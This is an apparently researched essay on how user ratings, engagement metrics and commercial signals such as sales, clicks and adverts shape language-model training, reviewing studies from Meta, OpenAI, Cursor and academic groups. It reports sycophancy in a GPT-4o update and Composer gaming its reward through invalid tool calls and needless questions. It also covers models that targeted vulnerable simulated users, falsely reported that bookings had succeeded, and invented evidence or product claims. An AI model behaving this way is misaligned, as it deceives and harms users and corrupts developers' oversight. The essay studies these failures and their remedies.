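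The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and Han and colleagues concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

The aggressive version also began to overuse "bye, sending love!" People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

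This is the omitted-variable bias described earlier, except that the word "bye" is credited for a pleasant ending rather than a product name for a discount. The goodbyes were easier to notice because anyone reading the answers could see they were out of place.

These results also allow an estimate of how large such a bias might be. "Bye" doubled the chance of a heart and became about four times as common in the aggressive version. In the earlier formula for reward training, that corresponds to a β of about 0.5. With that β, the software answer's small advantage over the spreadsheet answer would turn an even split into about 51.6% to 48.4%. The estimate is crude because Meta combined three rewards and used a different training method. Still, it suggests that a bias as small as the one in that example would be barely detectable after a single round of training.

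### How retention can shape training without a revenue label

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They used retention as a measure of satisfaction. They compared the reactions people gave on their first day with whether they were active between 8 and 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts they had sent and how many images they had generated.

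Users had 8 per cent higher odds of returning when the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7 per cent lower odds. The researchers chose hearts partly because of this result and partly because hearts tended to accompany encouraging answers in the examples they read.

Retention therefore influenced what the model learned, through the researchers' choice of which reaction to reward. The training data recorded only heart reactions, so an auditor who searched it for clicks, purchases or return visits would find none.

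Suppose a company can train its assistant on clicks of either a "this was correct" button or a heart, and users are more likely to return the next day after a warm answer than after a correct one. If the company picks the button that best predicts retention, it will pick the heart, and the next model will be warmer instead of more accurate. On a shopping assistant, the best predictor of retention might be a button that saves a recommended product. Training on that button would favour answers that recommend products, even though every click was sincere and nobody chose to train on sales.

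At Meta this influence was probably weak. Hearts predicted retention only slightly better than thumbs-ups did, and neither correlation shows that better answers bring people back, because friendly people may simply be more likely both to give hearts and to return. If the researchers counted hearts per message, the aggressive version's 28 per cent gain was a rise of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to return, that rise would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02 per cent. The researchers reported no retention results for the trained versions, and a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye might well lower retention.

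Meta's reward model could also affect which assistant reaches the public. For ten earlier versions of the assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta measured in live tests. Han and colleagues suggested using the reward model to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

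Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, made engagement an explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the model behind a product with millions of users, the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight of the versions followed the public launch in July 2024, and the team used conversations with released models to train later ones.

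The team measured engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of the test period in which a user was active, and *depth* is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Both are proxies for revenue.

The main reward came from trained raters who ranked answers by how engaging they were. Users' own reactions played a smaller part because Nie and colleagues found them noisy. They tried predicting five reactions and used two of them, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, to select answers for fine-tuning.

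In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. New features, including images that the chatbot could add without being asked, explain part of the increase.

Some changes clearly helped users. The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version to 5.8 per cent in the eighth, partly because raters marked such answers and rewrote them. But the seventh version did worse on a difficult mathematics test than the Llama model it was based on, scoring 50.5 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent.

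The twelfth version failed with real users, as breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably. Emoji use had also jumped in the eleventh and twelfth versions.

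The team responded by changing its instructions to raters and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell. The team also began to treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, so a company that watches its retraining closely can reverse an unwanted drift.

Nie and colleagues could correct the emojis because they were counting them. They also tracked the length of answers, unnecessary refusals, preachy language and repeated phrases. If an assistant began to recommend accounting program A more often than B, none of those measures would change. The company would also need to count recommendations and know how often each program should be recommended.

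### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback happened before ChatGPT had any adverts. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model very *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when it should not have. When a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI decided to withdraw the update within days.

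According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had found these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

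A small change in reward weights can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.10 lower on the main reward and 0.20 higher on predicted thumbs-ups. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs-ups a weight of 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.04 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. Users' preferences and the reward models are the same in both cases. Similarly, a commercial influence on ratings could stay harmless through several versions, then become visible when engineers give user feedback more weight for an unrelated reason.

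Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the users' response over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test could not have been an independent check, because OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they are likely to do the same during the test, so flattery will show up as an improvement in the results. An A/B test would have the same weakness if adverts were raising the ratings of some answers.

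Return visits also counted in the update's favour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that users in the A/B test had preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH did too much to keep conversations going, but the company released it.

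OpenAI had therefore used a proxy for revenue to help choose a model, whatever its reasons. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is reasonable, since people do go back to useful tools, but in this case the model that did better on this measure was one that many users found absurd within a day.

It is less certain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought that changes to ChatGPT's memory might have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a firmer internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quoted Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, as saying OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when using the feedback, and reported that the model designer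 Aidan McLaughlin blamed unintended effects of a system message. OpenAI published no experiment that separated these causes.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Staff credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users. OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, after lawsuits and reports had linked it to delusions and suicides.

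After the April failure, OpenAI said it would:

- block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if A/B tests looked good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
- explain the known limitations of each update.

These changes would make it easier to stop a biased model once somebody noticed the bias. Sycophancy was easy to notice because one conversation could reveal it, but a habit of recommending A over an equally good B would show up only when somebody compared many answers.

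According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal through new features or marketing, so the goal does not show that OpenAI trained a model to increase return visits.

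### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor's developers have shortened the retraining loop for Composer, their coding model, to about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how they release a version, turn programmers' responses into rewards, adjust the model, test it for serious faults and release the result. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

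Fast retraining lets each new version learn from responses to the version just before it, which reduces the risk of continuing to reward a behaviour after it has stopped helping. Nie and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained two chatbots from the same starting point. The one trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6 per cent greater depth of engagement than the one trained on prompts from earlier versions.

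In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues gave no sample sizes or margins of error. Even so, whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure of quality than a heart reaction, because a programmer who keeps the code has to work with it afterwards.

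Composer still found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to produce an instruction in a valid format. The developers originally discarded every example with an invalid instruction. Composer learned to produce invalid instructions when it was likely to fail at a task, which meant the failure never counted against it. The developers fixed this by treating invalid instructions as bad examples.

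The second exploit was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the number of edits would have kept falling sharply if the developers had not noticed the trend in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

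The first exploit shows the risk of leaving data out. Suppose a company discards conversations in which users hit their message limit, because frustration may have distorted the ratings. A model that handled difficult tasks by asking repeated questions until the messages ran out would then never receive a bad rating for it, which would create an incentive to waste users' messages.

Jackson and colleagues argued that training on real users makes exploits more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and object when a model doesn't help, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

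Training on user reactions works well when the user can see the failure. A programmer soon discovers that a file has not changed or that a program won't run. Commercial bias gives users much less to object to. Even with Composer, the developers caught the unnecessary questions through their own monitoring. Jackson and colleagues also limited their argument to rewards that capture what users want, and a rating affected by a discount does not.

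With a five-hour cycle, the first five rounds of the earlier A and B example could in principle take little more than a day. But each of Cursor's updates makes a limited adjustment to the existing model, whereas each round in the example estimated the products' scores from scratch. Fast updates would also let a company remove a bias quickly once it knew about it.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

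Companies rarely publish what happens when feedback goes badly wrong, and researchers can't ethically encourage real people to reward dangerous advice, so they use language models to simulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on its highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations with simulated users. The model had already received safety training and behaved well at the start in almost every case.

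The researchers built four situations. In one, people with problems such as addiction wanted encouragement to give in to them. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking system failed and the user could not see the error. The other two involved advice about a risky choice and questions about politics.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to do what the simulated users rewarded. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views.

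In the most important experiment, only 2 per cent of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant could see notes about each user's character, and it learned to give harmful advice to people described as easily influenced while treating everyone else properly. In one example, a chef named Mateo confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. The assistant praised him for facing the problem when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it answered the same message by telling him that his staff and family were to blame.

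Commercial bias could be uneven in the same way. If a discount raises ratings mainly among people who mention money worries, an assistant could learn to recommend the advertised product mostly to them. Its average recommendations would hardly change, and a test with typical users might not detect the bias. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model that had learned to target the 2 per cent scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training.

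Two remedies gave disappointing results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk people out of making them. When one user wanted a film festival pass, for example, the assistant suggested trying a shorter film first to see whether the subtitles were tiring. A filter that removed obvious sales talk could similarly leave subtler steering in place.

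A second simulation, in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), varied how many users were "biased", meaning that they rewarded support for harmful plans. GPT-4o mini played both biased and ordinary users in 50 therapy scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations, then tested it for deception in quite different situations, such as writing a misleading advert.

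| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 26.9% |
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

The figures reported by Hu and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that a biased group of just 10 per cent of users can noticeably increase deception. The percentages are consistent with a test of roughly 180 questions, on which chance alone typically moves a score by about three points. The rise from 27.9 to 30.5 per cent is within that range, and the model trained with 20 per cent biased users was less deceptive than the one trained with 10 per cent. The general upward trend is more persuasive, and suggests that bad feedback on one subject can affect honesty on others, though perhaps only when many users give it.

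Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, looked for the conditions that make this kind of training dangerous. They trained 11 models in three settings adapted from Williams and colleagues, where half of the users were vulnerable. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy setting but more in the settings for risky choices and politics.

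This was partly because the danger was more obvious in some settings than in others. The therapy setting openly described the assistant's role and the user's vulnerability, and larger models responded with more care. In the other two settings, the only clue was the user's writing style, which could suggest, for example, a wish for approval. Larger models were better at picking up this clue, and training taught them to exploit it. When Eshuijs and colleagues gave the assistant a therapist's role in the risky-choice setting and removed the clues in the writing style, larger models largely regained their advantage.

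Safety training also reduced harm. In the therapy setting, two medium-sized models without it became about as harmful as the smallest models with it. Eshuijs and colleagues' method compares five answers to the same message, so it can reinforce only behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. A model with good safety training seldom gives harmful advice, which leaves little to reinforce.

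Williams and colleagues' method had less of this protection. In each round it collected 160 conversations and trained on only the ten best and ten worst. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, about three of the 160 conversations will be with them, but if those users rate them enthusiastically, these could be three of the ten good examples. A company that trains only on its highest-rated answers gives a small group of delighted users similar influence.

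Safety training would probably protect less against commercial bias, because it teaches a model to avoid harm, and recommending product A over an equally good product B does no obvious harm. Assistants already recommend both products often, so even a cautious training method would have plenty of recommendations of A to reinforce.

All of this evidence comes from small models and simulated users. Eshuijs and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading models, and their simulated ratings often didn't match a second language model's judgments. The simulations can show that a training method is able to produce targeted harm, but not how often real users would reward that harm.

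### The case for keeping user feedback

A company could avoid contaminated ratings by ignoring user feedback and relying on paid raters or AI judges. Han and colleagues argued against depending on raters alone, because users' goals and values often differ from the raters'. The gains at Meta and Cursor, and the improvements Kleine Buening and colleagues obtained from ordinary user replies, suggest that the company would lose useful information.

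The most direct evidence comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used a language model to plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. One error, for example, removed a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve each answer with and without a simulated user's comment. They repeated the test on 1,000 examples with comments from real conversations.

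| Model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

AI judges often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a stronger model which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34 per cent of the large model's cases and 54 per cent of the small model's. A company that replaced user feedback with an AI judge could therefore reward polished answers that still contained the error.

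The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers used another AI judge to decide whether an answer had solved the problem. Its agreement with people was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The test also measured whether an answer addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that has read the comment. The models used the feedback to revise one answer at a time, so the experiment did not test whether training on it would improve later answers.

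The model that sorted the real comments also classified about half of them as unsuitable for general training. For example, someone may ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan, but the next person who wants pasta may not be vegan. Likewise, someone who asks for cheaper software after seeing an advert for a discount may want something that other users don't.

The case for keeping feedback is therefore strongest for written corrections. It does not automatically apply to thumbs-ups and hearts, which contain no claim for engineers to check. If the designer had written that one of the four accounting programs could not send invoices in euros, engineers could check that and correct the answer, whatever advert had appeared below it.

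## What models learn when sales or clicks are the reward

Hearts and thumbs-ups are only loosely tied to revenue. Other researchers have rewarded models directly for winning customers, getting clicks on adverts or changing people's minds. A company that does this intends its model to sell, unlike one whose ratings are contaminated by accident. But training reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. In these experiments, the commercial term of the earlier rating formula, or something like it, is nearly the whole reward, so they show what a model learns when that term is strong.

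These results are a better guide to what would happen if clicks or purchases leaked into a chat model's training data than if discounts influenced users' thumbs-ups. In the first case, training would reward the model for persuading people, much as it does here. In the second, the model would be more likely to favour certain products without learning to exaggerate.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

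*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for customers makes models less honest by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches. Each model received the description of an electronic product sold on Amazon and wrote competing one-paragraph pitches for it. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them.

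One training method fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers chose and the reasoning the model had written before it. The other also trained the model to predict customers' comments, which could teach it why a pitch worked. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o flagged pitches that might count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 18 of 20 sampled pitches.

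| Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on chosen pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on chosen pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. These figures use different scales and come from different versions of Llama. The version trained only on chosen pitches won 6.3 percentage points more than half of the customers' choices. The deception figure is a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, in the version that also learned from comments. In the version that gained 6.3 points, deceptive pitches rose by only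 5.7 per cent.

The 14 per cent rise amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. With counts this small, chance alone typically moves the difference by about seven pitches.

The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single figure. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The deceptive share rose after training in all eight combinations of customer set, model and training method, by 6 to 57 per cent. The comparisons overlap, because each untrained result was the baseline for two of them, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

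Qwen's 57 per cent rise came with almost no gain in sales. The rise may be partly chance, because the number of flagged pitches was small, going from about 9 to 15. If the rise is real, training on sales can make a model less honest with little gain in sales, and a company that tracked only its revenue would not notice.

The prompt always told the model to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description", but this did not prevent false claims. In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case without mentioning what it was made of. After training on chosen pitches, the model praised the case's "high-quality materials". The version also trained on comments said the case was made of silicone, which the description did not mention. El and Zou did not test the model without the instruction, so it may still have prevented some false claims. More than 97 per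 cent of the trained models' pitches for these customers passed the check.

Real people also preferred pitches from the Llama version trained on comments. In 925 choices, 38 participants picked them over the originals 56.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as simulated customers did. However, the participants compared only the pitches. El and Zou noted that real users may know enough to penalise invented details, which would weaken the incentive to invent them.

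Rewarding popularity did not always produce more falsehood, either. El and Zou also trained the models to win likes for posts about news stories. With the comment-based method, the share of posts containing numbers that were not in the story rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama.

### Clicks on Facebook adverts

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on real clicks. AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and the advertiser decides which ones to use. Unlike an assistant, it doesn't answer questions from the public, who see its text only in adverts.

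Some advertisers had already tried several human-written texts with the same picture and target audience. The researchers turned these trials into about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click, as better. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the better text in only about 57 per cent of new cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then trained a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to write texts that get high scores from the reward model, with penalties for long texts and for moving too far from the model's original behaviour.

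In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate selected adverts. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 1 to 13 per cent). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions of their adverts.

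A reward model can therefore be little better than chance on any single pair of texts and still change what people do, because training applies the same slight preference to every text the language model writes. A reward model that picked up only a slight influence of adverts on users' ratings could also have an effect. But other influences on those ratings could outweigh it, whereas AdLlama's reward model learned to predict only clicks.

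The test gives no evidence about honesty because Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and numbers of adverts without checking whether the adverts were true. When they trained the model for too long, the text became irrelevant or repetitive even as the predicted score kept rising, so they used a second reward model and a small group of human raters to decide which version to keep.

### Rewarding a change of mind

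Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked more closely at which tactics such training encourages. They rewarded changes in belief instead of sales. They used criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913 because each case came with a fixed list of evidence they could check every claim against.

The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror that the defendant was guilty. After each turn the juror gave a probability of guilt, and the model's reward was essentially the rise in that probability by the end. A "stubborn" juror started at 10 per cent and a neutral one at 50 per cent.

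Training worked very well as persuasion. With the stubborn juror, the average rise grew from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. Three harmful tactics grew most:

- **False information**, meaning evidence that was not on the list. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.
- **Misrepresentation**, meaning a distorted account of evidence that was on the list.
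- **Belief coercion**, meaning telling the juror what to conclude, as in "I urge you to update your belief".

In a trial held decades before surveillance video existed, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, even though its prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented.

Lying was unusually effective in this set-up because the juror's prompt stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so the juror resisted invented evidence less than a wary shopper would. Logical argument, an honest method, was also associated with larger changes in belief across 8,800 recorded trials. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever the model found first.

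After the courtroom training, Wei and colleagues asked the models to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task the models had not practised. Qwen3-8B invented more than twice as many claims as it had before training.

Before the persuasion training began, listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the smaller model's use of harmful tactics by 6 per cent and the larger model's by 14 per cent. Fine-tuning on clean examples from GPT-5.4 mini, a stronger model, had a larger effect. But both benefits faded once training rewarded persuasion alone. The model's written reasoning sometimes showed that it could identify the forbidden tactics, but it still used them.

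A penalty for each harmful tactic lasted better, at a price in persuasiveness:

| Training | Harmful tactics, Qwen3-4B | Harmful tactics, Qwen3-8B | Change in belief shift, Qwen3-4B | Change in belief shift, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion reward only | over +25% | over +25% | about +76% | about +132% |
| With a penalty and a list of tactics | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| With a penalty, a list and clean examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

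The run in the first row started from a different prompt and was half as long, so the comparison is approximate. Still, the penalised models achieved less than half of the possible gain in persuasiveness, which would mean lost revenue for a company paid per sale. The penalty also reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion and invention.

Teaching the model to recognise invented evidence made its detection almost perfect, but the model still used about as many harmful tactics as before.

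A commercial reward may act partly by strengthening habits that models already have. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found that off-the-shelf models tried to mislead each other about private information when they bargained, though they were poor at exploiting what the other side didn't know. Training for profit can also improve some other behavior. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller model trained against simulated buyers captured more of the value of each deal, followed the market's protocol better and allocated products more accurately. Following a protocol is easier to check than honesty, and a reward can include it directly.

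### How far other training dilutes the signal

One objection to applying these results to ChatGPT is that selling or persuading was almost the only goal in the experiments. In ChatGPT's training, an accidental commercial signal might add one percentage point to the thumbs-up rate of some answers, and thumbs-ups are a small part of that training. On this view, the much larger amount of training for helpfulness and safety would outweigh that signal.

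The strength of the objection depends on whether the other training opposes the commercial behaviour. Suppose a company's reward gives some weight to sales and the rest to helpfulness. Recommending accounting program A scores 0.5 higher on sales than recommending B, and the two recommendations are equally helpful. An exaggerated pitch also scores 0.5 higher on sales than an honest one, but 0.1 lower on helpfulness. If the assistant starts by choosing each option half the time, the earlier formula for reward training, with a β of 0.1, gives these results:

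| Weight on sales | Recommends A over B | Exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 27% |
| 1% | 51% | 28% |
| 10% | 62% | 40% |
| 100% | 99% | 99% |

Helpfulness training discourages exaggeration, so training favours exaggeration over honesty only once sales have a weight of about 17 per cent. But helpfulness training does not favour B over A, so any weight on sales tilts the model towards A. Dilution makes that tilt small but does not remove it. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases does not depend on them. The objection is therefore strong for the lies measured by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues, and weaker for quiet favouritism between similar products, which neither team measured.

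Experiments with other signals also suggest that dilution can fail. At Meta, a weight of only 0.1 on predicted hearts changed a chatbot's tone. In the therapy simulation by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target 2 per cent of users, and the effect showed little sign of weakening when that share was even smaller. The safety examples that failed to stop it came from general collections, so they probably included few conversations like those in which manipulation was rewarded.

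The penalty in the courtroom experiment was more effective because it applied to the same conversations as the reward for persuasion. The amount of safety training may therefore matter less than whether it covers the situations where the model is rewarded for sales or clicks.

Hu and colleagues came closest to measuring how much bad data a model can absorb. Separately from their work on biased users, they mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training examples in different proportions and tested two small models for deception on other subjects:

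| Bad examples relative to ordinary ones | Deceptive answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Deceptive answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9% | 25.7% |
| 2% | 22.8% | not reported |
| 5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| 20% | 26.3% | 23.5% |
| 30% | not reported | 30.6% |
| 50% | not reported | 26.7% |

Qwen became more deceptive with a little bad data and then levelled off. Llama showed no clear pattern. Hu and colleagues concluded that Llama needed about 30 per cent bad data to become more deceptive, but its score at 50 per cent was close to its score with none. Chance can move each score by about three points, so only Qwen's overall rise is persuasive. After fine-tuning on data with 1 per cent bad examples, Qwen's score on a test of honesty under pressure was 25 per cent lower than before, and Llama's was 8 per cent lower. The models' scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding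 did not systematically fall, so a company that checked only those abilities would have found nothing wrong.

These results make it risky to assume that a small amount of contaminated data is harmless. They do not carry over directly to adverts, because wrong medical advice is a clear error in a few examples, whereas contaminated ratings add a slight bias across many answers that are individually acceptable.

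### The missing dose-response experiment

None of these studies varied the strength of a commercial signal within an otherwise normal training mix. To test this, researchers could take a model with ordinary helpfulness and safety training and build a log of shopping conversations about pairs of equally good products. They would randomly pick one product in each pair as the advertised one, then raise the thumbs-up rate of answers recommending it by 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percentage points. The rest of the training data would stay the same.

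After training, researchers would ask each model for recommendations with no adverts present and count how often it chose the advertised product. They would also need to vary the share of training that comes from user ratings, since a one-point effect could be harmless at one share and visible at another. Several training runs at each share would show how much the results vary by chance. Repeating the process over several rounds of retraining would show whether the bias toward the advertised product grows.

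The measurement would have to be much more precise than in the existing studies. Researchers would need about 40,000 answers from each model to distinguish one that recommends the advertised product 51 per cent of the time from one that does so 50 per cent of the time. That is roughly 40 times the number of pitches El and Zou checked per model. The answers could be short, and a program could count the product names, so most of the cost would come from the training runs.

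## Counterfactual logging and other ways to remove the bias

A company can keep learning from its users without accepting the effect of adverts on their ratings. If it stored the right information at the time, it can estimate how users would have rated the same answers with no advert beside them. *Counterfactual logging* means storing that information, and the name covers two practices:

- **Recording probabilities.** Whenever the system shows or withholds an advert, it stores the *propensity*, the probability with which it made that choice.
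- **Recording would-be adverts.** The company withholds adverts from a random group of users and notes each time one would otherwise have appeared.

Neither practice removes any bias by itself. Engineers still have to use the log to correct the ratings before training.

### Recording the probability of each choice

An ordinary log can mislead even when every entry is accurate. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with an old comparison of kidney stone treatments. A minor procedure succeeded in 83 per cent of cases and open surgery in 78 per cent. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). The minor procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat.

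Adverts could produce the same illusion. If they appear mainly beside answers to people who are about to buy something, and those people are easy to please, adverts will seem to raise ratings even if they have no effect. Engineers can split the data by how close people are to buying, as the doctors could by stone size, but only if somebody measured it. Choosing at random when to show adverts also deals with causes that nobody measured, because the choice has no connection with a user's mood or plans.

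Bottou and colleagues tested this on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advert could appear above the search results only if its score passed a threshold. On some pages, the system multiplied the threshold by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and recorded the number. The researchers collected 22 million such pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of a lower threshold, they gave more weight to pages where the random number was low.

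The researchers checked the method on a separate group of pages where Bing had lowered the threshold by about 18 per cent, and the estimates closely matched the measured results. The randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent adverts but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue. Engineers can reuse a randomised log to answer questions they had not thought of when they collected it, such as what would happen if the threshold varied with the search.

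### Recording adverts that would have appeared

The other practice comes from measuring whether adverts bring in customers. A company can withhold an advert from a random control group, but most people in either group would not have seen it anyway, and their purchases add noise. Some advertisers therefore show the control group a charity's advert instead, to identify the people the real one would have reached.

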